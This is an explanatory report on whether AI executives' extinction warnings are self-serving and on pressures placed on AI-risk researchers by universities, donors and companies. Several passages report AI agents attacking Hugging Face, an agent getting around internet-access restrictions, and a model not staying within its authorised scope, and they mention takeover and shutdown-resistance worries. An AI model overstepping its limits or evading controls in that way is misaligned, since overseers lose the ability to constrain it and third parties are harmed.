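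OpenAI's behaviour in Europe fits the accusation quite well. In 2023, while Altman was warning about superintelligence, OpenAI lobbied against automatically treating general-purpose models like its own as "high-risk" under the AI Act, as Time magazine reported that June. Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days. The European Union has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring. But the European Commission justified the delay as simplification for business, a familiar argument that does not depend on the risk of extinction.

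Osborne's theory fits Anthropic less well. If warnings of catastrophe protected a company from ordinary liability, Anthropic should have been among the best protected, yet it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over pirated books. Amodei also writes in his November essay that AI regulation "should not weaken" existing liability for harm, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. This is the opposite of what Osborne's theory predicts, though Amodei may have other motives for saying it.

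### Do they put executives in charge of the debate?

Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute in New York, told Nature in 2023 that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". If she is right, talk of extinction should give executives more influence and other people less.

Executives certainly have influence. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise internal controls and outside auditors, but which nobody can enforce in court. In their analysis of the distraction argument, Swoboda and colleagues separate the question of whether executives have influence from whether they owe it to talk of extinction. They think it more likely comes from the power and money that executives already had.

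Critics also disagree about who would control a body that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed to set safety standards. Government and industry would run it in partnership. The Tribune's comment article *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that companies would have too much influence over it and suggests that Amodei may be trying to pre-empt government regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's adviser on AI, thinks the body would in practice be a government agency. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

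The warnings have also helped people who want to ban superintelligence, which the leading AI companies are trying to build. If the companies' executives started the conversation about extinction in order to control it, they have had little success. More than 1,000 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

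### Do they produce rules that only large companies can meet?

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had argued earlier that alarm about an all-powerful AI benefits the leading developers by stifling competition. A start-up with ten employees often can't pay for the lawyers and audits that a large company can.

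If companies warn of extinction to get such rules, they should support the rules when legislators propose them. California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was a good test. Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut the models down.

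OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, fifteen months after the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules should be federal. Meta, whose representatives had been calling fears of extinction overblown, also opposed it. Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

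Two of the companies whose leaders had warned of extinction fought the most important bill meant to prevent it. This is poor evidence that they planned to raise barriers for competitors, but it suggests that executives found it easier to support action on extinction in general than to support any particular law. Altman also changed his position on licensing. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) records that after the launch of ChatGPT he called for "some sort of global licensing and regulatory framework" for the most advanced systems. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

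Anthropic has been more consistent. It endorsed SB 53, the weaker law that California passed in 2025, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI instead asked for companies that follow federal or European rules to count as compliant. Amodei also fought an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and he still wants states to be free to go further than federal law. A company that simply wanted light regulation would have welcomed a ban on state laws.

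The strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals and not on a start-up with ten employees. This counts against a reply Sacks could make, that Anthropic wants heavy regulation because it can afford to comply.

His accusation is more convincing when applied to Amodei's proposal that companies coordinate how fast they develop AI. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that competitors who agree to slow down together are behaving like a cartel, and Amodei admits that legal obstacles mean some forms of coordination would need government support. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage may be the only way to get companies to agree, but it would also protect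 whoever is ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times made a similar complaint, accusing Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold back Chinese AI.

### What did caution cost in 2026?

Executives give up little by warning of extinction, so the best evidence of whether they believe their warnings is what they sacrifice. Suppose someone thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to be sincere or pretending. If 90% of sincere leaders would give speeches about extinction, and 60% of pretenders would too, a speech raises the probability of sincerity only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. If half of sincere leaders would delay an important model, but only a tenth of pretenders would, a delay raises it to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) = 83%. These percentages are invented, but an action that requires sacrifice is better evidence whenever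 pretenders are much less willing than sincere leaders to take it.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused further work on its most capable models because an agent had got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

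Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted it.

| Step in 2026 | What it cost the company | How it could also serve the company |
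|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | time on its best models | prevents another embarrassing attack |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | sales | avoids liability for a model that exceeds its instructions |
| OpenAI asks for mandatory national rules | nothing until Congress acts | national rules could replace stricter state laws |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown | some risk to the stock market listing | slows competitors as well |
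| Anthropic delays training | at least six weeks of its lead | gives it time to protect its models from theft |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | probably little | supports its case for a law that binds everyone |

Self-interest, defined broadly enough, can explain every step in the table. This weakens the accusation, because an explanation that fits a company's warnings, silence, pauses and releases doesn't predict anything. It is more useful to ask whether a company with no fear of its own models would have done the same. OpenAI might well have, since its agents had just attacked another company and it had to respond somehow. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain without such fear, because its rivals were not waiting. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press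 Office* (2026).

There is evidence against Anthropic too. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. It released two new frontier models in November before announcing a pause in such releases. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is to the company's disadvantage.

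Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. His position is as convenient as Amodei's, since Meta is trying to catch up and a coordinated slowdown could make that harder.

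*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the founders of both companies really feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI, and that the market then turned their own companies into such corporations. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying, and it fits the mixed record better than pure sincerity or pure marketing does.

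### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

If Amodei would say that AI is dangerous whether or not it was, his saying so is not evidence either way. Solar panel manufacturers profit from concern about climate change, but the planet is still warming. The evidence that tobacco companies were wrong about smoking came from studies showing that it causes cancer, though the companies' profits were a good reason to look at those studies.

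A speaker's interest matters most where outsiders have to take the speaker's word. Anyone can examine the argument that a system with a badly specified goal would resist shutdown, whoever makes it. The attack on Hugging Face is well documented, because the victim disclosed it and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated. But Amodei's worry that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months depends a lot on his own judgement of where the technology is going, and he runs a company that benefits if people believe in its progress.

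Independent evaluators could check more of these claims. Six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative says METR receives money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a reason to want some evaluators without them, though they don't show that the evaluators' findings are wrong.

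The accusation of self-interest is much weaker against academics who have no stake in the companies. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely, and a ban on superintelligence would not increase AI companies' profits. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and giving a high estimate in a survey does not promote anyone's product. Some of these researchers work for AI companies or own shares in them, but that can hardly explain such a widespread answer. Even Calo, who thinks the companies benefit from the 2023 statement, believes that most of its signatories are sincere.

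Academics can also benefit from the positions they take. They can attract grants from worried donors by warning of extinction, or readers who are tired of the subject by dismissing it. Osborne co-founded a science communication firm, which presumably benefits when he gets attention, but this doesn't weaken his argument about liability.

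## Have universities and their funders penalised researchers for their views on AI risk?

Academics who own no shares in an AI company still need a university to employ them and someone to pay for their research. No university is publicly known to have formally banned discussion of existential risk from AI or disciplined anyone for it, but a case could have gone unnoticed because universities handle many personnel matters privately. Public complaints concern an institute that Oxford closed after years of restrictions, a paper that alarmed its authors' colleagues, and the money that donors and companies give to universities.

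### Attempts to punish American scholars

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, keeps a database of attempts to punish scholars at American universities for what they say. Under its published methodology (FIRE, 2026), a case counts if somebody publicly demands a punishment or a university imposes one without outside pressure. Attempts to make a journal retract a paper also count. Criticism without a demand doesn't count, however harsh, and neither do death threats.

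FIRE sorts the cases into 22 topics, such as race, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but AI is not one of them. A professor who got into trouble over a lecture on extinction would probably appear under "scientific views" or "other", so someone would have to read those entries one by one to check for such a case. The database's list of outcomes includes dismissal, suspension and blocked research, but not the loss of a grant, which is a common complaint in this dispute.

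The figures do show that American academics in general are under pressure. FIRE's *The worst of both worlds for campus free speech* (2025) counts a record 525 cases in 2025, almost three-fifths of them from a single event at the U.S. Naval Academy. Counting that event as one case reduces the total to 216, still above the previous record of 203 in 2021. Politicians were involved in 114 of the 2025 cases, compared with 102 in the previous 25 years combined.

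A book review in The UnPopulist reports 239 cases since the beginning of 2025, excluding the Naval Academy. The pressure came from the right in 218 of them and from the left in 12, and the other nine were not political. FIRE infers the direction from what it knows about the people making the demands, so some cases could be misclassified. In 2025, 29 scholars lost their jobs, 18 of them over social media comments about the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, according to The Highland County Press.

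Most of these cases begin when a scholar says something politically controversial. Extinction from AI has not divided Americans by party as Gaza or race has, so politicians have had less reason to go after professors for talking about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, recently endorsed the same declaration on AI policy. Researchers who see colleagues lose their jobs over a post may become more careful about every subject, including AI, but FIRE's figures can't show whether that has happened.

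FIRE compiles its database from public information and warns that it misses an unknown number of incidents, especially quiet pressure from administrators. The best-known complaints related to AI risk are about this kind of pressure, and they come from Britain, which the database doesn't cover.

### "Democratising Risk"

One of these complaints comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study human extinction themselves. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised the way their field thinks about existential risk. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so some of the people they criticised were their colleagues. They call the growing academic interest in human extinction "commendable and overdue", and want the research to continue with different methods.

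Their target is what they call the techno-utopian approach, which in their view has dominated the field since Nick Bostrom's first papers on it. It combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism, the view that it is valuable to explore forms of life beyond the present human one;
- total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, so that creating more happy lives makes the world better;
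- strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people should choose whatever has the best effects on the far future.

Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold all three beliefs, yet the field builds them into its definitions. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, another billion years of sustainable and fair human life without much new technology would belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. They also worry that people who believe so much value is at stake could justify dangerous measures to protect it. They propose studying how humanity might die out separately from what future it ought to have, borrowing better methods from other risk research, and letting far more people take part in the decisions.

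A note in the paper lists some of the field's donors. By December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, not all of it about extinction, and more than $14 million to the institute where Cremer worked. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded the centre where Kemp worked. Either institution could have lost a lot of money if a few donors had taken offence.

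Cremer and Kemp later said that colleagues who feared for their funding had put pressure on them over the paper. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer writes that disagreeing with effective altruists about their core assumptions had become "rather exhausting", and that by 2021 effective altruists funded, populated and drove the whole field of existential risk. When effective altruists discussed the dispute online, some considered the reported threats serious whatever one thought of the paper. Others pointed out that the account was the two researchers' own summary of a long process of private conversations, emails and comments on drafts.

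The donations are well documented, but the evidence of pressure is testimony. The pressure evidently did not stop the paper, which names both institutions on its first page. A funder may have been prepared to punish critics, or the colleagues who advised keeping quiet may only have assumed that it would. If they only assumed it, the funder did nothing wrong, but the advice was just as unpleasant to receive.

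A few rich donors and a lot of people on short contracts are enough to create such fears, even if no funder makes a threat. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute almost from the start, explains in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. He considers this a strength because the institute could take a chance on unusual people. But a junior researcher who probably has to find a new job soon, in a field with few funders, has a good reason not to annoy any of them.

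Cremer and Kemp describe pressure on people who take extinction seriously but criticise the dominant theory of existential risk. David Krueger describes pressure in the other direction, on machine learning researchers who feared for their careers if they brought the subject up at all. Both accounts could be accurate, because a view that is embarrassing to hold in a computer science department can be compulsory in a small institute nearby.

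### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

In April 2024 Oxford closed the institute where Cremer had worked. Bostrom had founded it in 2005 within the Faculty of Philosophy, and it did more than any other university institute to make extinction from AI an academic subject. At its peak it had around 40 staff. These are the main events of its last years:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
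| 2018 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant of £13.3 million, from the largest donation in the faculty's history up to then |
| 2020 | the faculty freezes the institute's hiring and fundraising, with occasional exceptions for hiring |
| 2021 | the AI governance team leaves Oxford and becomes an independent organisation |
| late 2022 | the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, a big donor to effective altruism, collapse in a fraud |
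| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes a racist email he wrote in 1996, with an apology, and Oxford suspends him |
| August 2023 | Oxford's investigation ends in his favour |
| late 2023 | the faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | the institute closes |

In the closing statement on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute blames "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg calls the last years "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent because the institute could not hire. Bostrom, in a statement that The Oxford Times reprinted, spoke of "a pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy". He pointed out that the philosophy faculty ran the institute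 even though most of its researchers were no longer philosophers.

The university has said much less about the closure. The journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed former staff, sent Oxford a detailed list of questions. According to his *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Oxford replied with the short statement it had already issued, which said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute. In the same statement, Oxford recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. A spokesperson also thanked the research team and called the decision difficult, Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford said it lacked the "operational bandwidth"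 to manage the institute.

That reason is more believable than it sounds, because people on the institute's side partly confirm it. Sandberg mentions the faculty's limited administrative capacity as one cause of the unspent money. He also writes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics", and admits that it made several serious missteps in dealing with other parts of the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough heard about were small, such as travelling without a risk assessment, or leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill for a visitor's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with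 the university.

The freeze began in 2020, before Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light and before Bostrom's email became public, so neither scandal can have caused it. Either could have influenced the decision about contracts in late 2023. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. If the email did play a part, Oxford penalised him for something he wrote at 23, before he worked there, and not for his views on AI.

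The faculty does not seem to have objected to research on extinction as such, since others who had done it stayed at Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and had published a working paper on existential risk and economic growth, was still open when Ough's article appeared in November 2024. He describes it as less zany and "more academically legible". Toby Ord, who wrote a popular book on existential risk while at the closed institute, now works on AI governance elsewhere in Oxford. The restrictions also affected research unrelated to AI. Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a COVID-19 forecasting project to the whole world, and a donor offered to pay, but the university found it too difficult to accept the grant.

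There is some evidence of disdain for the institute. Sandberg writes that many of its topics once provoked "sneers of derision", and an academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". Some former staff believe the restrictions were designed to throttle their work. Ough reports that they also suspect the faculty of sabotaging a plan to move the institute to the physics department.

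Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, gave Ough a simpler explanation. He said the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A faculty with those values would treat a lot of research on extinction badly even if it had nothing against the subject, and it would probably have been just as unhappy with forty people working on another subject.

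The documented events are a freeze, the loss of many researchers and a closure, all of which affected people who warn of extinction. Nothing published so far shows that Oxford did any of this because of what they studied. The university could clarify much of this by explaining why the faculty imposed the freeze.

The institute also tried to use the influence of its biggest funder, Open Philanthropy, by asking it to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was not well received. If Google had asked a vice-chancellor to loosen the rules for a laboratory it paid for, critics of the industry would call that interference, with some justification, and the same standard should apply to a foundation concerned about extinction.

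### Donors who worry about extinction

In its early years the institute lacked donors. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer prestigious research with a track record and a clear place in one discipline, and that the institute started with none of these. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The insurance company Amlin later paid £0.9 million for research on how errors in shared risk models could spread through the insurance industry, which was useful but only distantly related to human extinction.

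After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, the institute's funding improved greatly. The European Research Council, an ordinary academic funder, awarded it €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. So the usual funders were not closed to these researchers, although a title about uncertainty probably helped. Open Philanthropy's grants had fewer conditions, and Sandberg says they let the institute expand its research where its members thought it would make the most difference.

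This money worries critics for the same reason that it pleased the institute. If a few donors pay for a whole field, they largely decide which questions its researchers study. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a report by Nitasha Tiku on donor money and AI safety at Stanford and other universities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a later version of Price and Connelly's reply to Nature, cites that report. In 2026 the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the same donors had paid hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, through grants and nonprofits, to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI is a serious matter. The people trained with this money found jobs in universities, AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. The Inquirer lists Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, among the most influential of these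 donors.

Funding research on extinction does not penalise academics who think the subject is nonsense. The Inquirer's report names no academic who lost a post or a grant for saying so. A critic can reasonably reply that young researchers go where there is funding, and that a department with five donor-funded posts in AI safety and none in AI ethics will soon appear to take a side. But the department has not necessarily lost anything, because the donor might otherwise have given it nothing. Donors such as the Ford Foundation also fund research on present harms.

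A donor can pay for work on a topic or for a particular conclusion, and only the second clearly conflicts with academic freedom. The Inquirer describes an example of the first from outside universities, an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that supported people who make online videos. The fellowship required 60% of their output during those weeks to deal with AI's effects on society. They could cover automation at work instead of extinction, and the fellowship did not require a particular conclusion. Most research grants work the same way. The boundary is less clear in practice, because someone who depends on a renewal may guess which conclusions the donor would like.

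Two of these donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, so a researcher who depends on their grants might hesitate to criticise that company as well as the theory of existential risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is very worried about AI, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. He was speaking of the movement as a whole and did not say that any donor had asked for this.

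Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, thinks the money on both sides has polarised the field. In her view, politicians now either embrace or reject AI safety, at a time when the effects of AI on civil rights need more attention. This would hurt researchers who study AI's present harms even if nobody had ever pressured them.

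### Company money and the Dutch letters

Companies are the other large source of outside money, and some academics would rather not take it. On 27 June 2025 a group of Dutch researchers, about half of them at Radboud University, published an open letter to the country's universities, *Stop het onkritisch invoeren van AI-technologieën in het hoger onderwijs* ("Stop the uncritical introduction of AI technologies in higher education"). By the autumn it had 1,393 signatures, 1,307 of them verified, though many of the signatories are students and a few work outside universities.

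The letter asks universities to reconsider their direct financial ties with AI companies, keep AI products out of their software, ban the use of AI for student assignments, stop repeating the industry's hype and strengthen academic freedom. It compares the technology industry to tobacco and oil companies. It argues that company funding creates conflicts of interest, and that academics must always be able to object to AI on reasoned grounds.

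The researchers don't mention extinction in their letter. They are worried about present harms, above all that chatbots stop students from learning to think and write for themselves. They cite work by prominent critics of extinction warnings, such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, so any pressure from company money would in their case affect the critics' side of the dispute. The researchers ask for protection, but they name nobody who lost a job or a grant for criticising AI. They also don't say how much money Dutch universities get from AI companies.

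The letter's demands also conflict to some extent. The proposed ban would take away some teaching freedom from a lecturer who wants students to use a chatbot for an assignment and then critique its answer. The letter calls for academic freedom to enforce "these principles and standards" in the classroom, which helps only lecturers who share them. Universities can set rules against cheating, and the letter compares using AI to buying essays. That comparison fits a student who submits a chatbot's text as their own much better than one who uses a chatbot in an exercise the lecturer designed.

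*Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), a counter-letter published two weeks later, argues that AI tools can help students, especially disabled ones, and that professors should be free to change how they teach. By November 2025 it had one signature, from a researcher in Sausalito, so it is weak evidence of what Dutch academics think. It still repeats the demand that scholarly discussion be free from "the conflicts of interest caused by industry funding".

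The effect of company money on what researchers say about extinction is also hard to predict, because the companies disagree about it. Someone with a grant from Meta might prefer not to warn of superintelligence, while someone who hopes to work for Anthropic might prefer not to mock the idea. The companies' interests are more alike on present harms, since none of them wants its product criticised for being biased or making students lazy.

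Measuring this money's influence would require identifying which academics receive it and comparing their publications with those of similar colleagues who don't. Even a clear difference would be ambiguous, because companies can choose researchers who already agree with them. Following the same researchers before and after they get a grant would be more informative, as would tracking the funding of those who publish something unwelcome. The same tests would work for Coefficient Giving and for the foundations that fund research on present harms.

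## Have AI companies and governments restricted what researchers say?

Companies can restrict their own employees much more directly than the academics they fund. They write the contracts that employees sign when they join and leave, and they can dismiss people for what they say unless a law or contract forbids it. Governments have similar powers over scientists who work for or with them, and both companies and governments have used these powers. The best-documented interference with research papers involved work on AI's present harms, while OpenAI's contracts for departing employees covered criticism of any kind, including warnings of extinction.

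### Papers that companies did not like

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics at Google, left the company after a dispute about a paper on large language models, the systems that later became the basis of ChatGPT. She and several other Google researchers had written about racial bias in these systems and submitted the paper to a conference. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw it, but they disagree about most of what else happened.

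Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", according to MIT Technology Review (2020). He also said that Gebru and her colleagues had submitted it before Google finished reviewing it. By his account, as VentureBeat reported, Gebru threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says she had only asked to discuss a last day after her holiday, and that Google fired her immediately over an email to colleagues. She thought the company wanted to warn other employees not to speak up, according to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. More than 1,200 Google employees signed a letter calling the affair "unprecedented research censorship", according to NDTV (2020).

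The request to withdraw the paper matters more here than whether she resigned. Companies do review papers before publication, and Google may have thought this one was weak. That explanation is less convincing because Google did not review papers only for quality. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes a separate review for "sensitive topics", which Google introduced that year. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy began in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race or gender. The list of topics included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, religion and self-driving vehicles.

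In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Reuters reports, citing internal correspondence, that a senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. Asking for a positive tone can affect a paper's conclusions, unlike checking it for trade secrets.

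"Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the center of Gebru's dispute with Google, still came out in 2021, and the dispute probably brought it far more readers than the conference would have. But when a less prominent employee quietly softens or drops a paper, there is no similar public record.

OpenAI has faced a similar accusation about its economic research. In late 2025 Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four people who said the company had become reluctant to publish findings on how AI could damage the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and working as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing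 Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. This case is weaker than the one against Google because the four sources are anonymous and describe a general reluctance, not an order to withdraw a particular paper.

Companies would understandably be more nervous about papers like these than about papers on extinction. A paper on bias in language models criticises a product in use now, and customers can respond by suing or going elsewhere. Research on how a future superintelligence might escape control doesn't criticise any current product. The difference has shrunk since the attack on Hugging Face, because research on loss of control can now embarrass a company about something its own models did.

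### A director's paper

Companies also object to work that their people publish elsewhere. In October 2023 Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher on OpenAI's board of directors, published "Decoding Intentions", a paper written with colleagues. It criticised the hype ChatGPT had set off and the "race to the bottom" in safety that may have followed, and it praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

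Sam Altman reprimanded Toner in an email, Futurism reported, citing the New York Times. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach. He also tried to have her removed from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. In November, Toner and other directors removed Altman. He returned within days after employees threatened to leave, and Toner resigned. In her first long interview about the affair, she accused him of repeated dishonesty, Fortune (2024) reported.

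Altman had some grounds for complaint. Directors have a duty to the organisation they oversee, and most chief executives would object if a director publicly compared the company unfavourably with a competitor during a government investigation. But this board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its job included supervising Altman. A chief executive who tries to remove a director for criticising the company's approach to safety weakens that supervision.

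Academic freedom could protect Toner's work at Georgetown, but it gave her no claim to her other role, a seat on OpenAI's board. Her criticism was about how carefully companies release their products, which affects both the risk of extinction and present harms.

### Contracts that forbade criticism

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life, and even admitting that it existed would break it, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (the share in the company they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and so risked losing nearly $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

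Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Pixel Envy's blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* compares his apology with Vox's reporting. OpenAI then apologised and removed the provision from its standard paperwork. CNBC reported that it also released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says this freed most of them.

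People who might lose a million dollars by speaking will mostly keep quiet, so the company has no reason to carry out its threat. Because the agreement was itself secret, nobody can know how many people held back or what they would have said. The terms are good evidence of a restriction on talk of extinction, because they were in writing and OpenAI admitted to them. But they did not single out that subject, and applied equally to a former employee who feared extinction and to one who had found that ChatGPT was biased.

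Employees sometimes quit so they can speak more freely, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google in 2023. His departure doesn't show that Google had silenced him, since people also hold back out of consideration for their employer without being asked to. Giving up a salary for that freedom would be much harder for a junior engineer than for Hinton, who was a famous scientist at the end of a long career.

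### The "right to warn"

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former employees from their promises, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- no contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through money that people have already earned;
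- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture in which employees may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories listed risks ranging from inequality and misinformation to human extinction. William Saunders, one of them, counts an argument that a system is causing harm now, or could later, as a "risk-related concern" (Saunders, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). By that definition, the principles would protect someone who reports a biased product as much as someone who fears losing control of a future one.

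Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who gave his name. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said part of the reason was that OpenAI's joining agreements had historically threatened people with losing vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. Hilton welcomed the end of the exit terms but said employees could still fear dismissal and lawsuits, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. OpenAI answered that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial".

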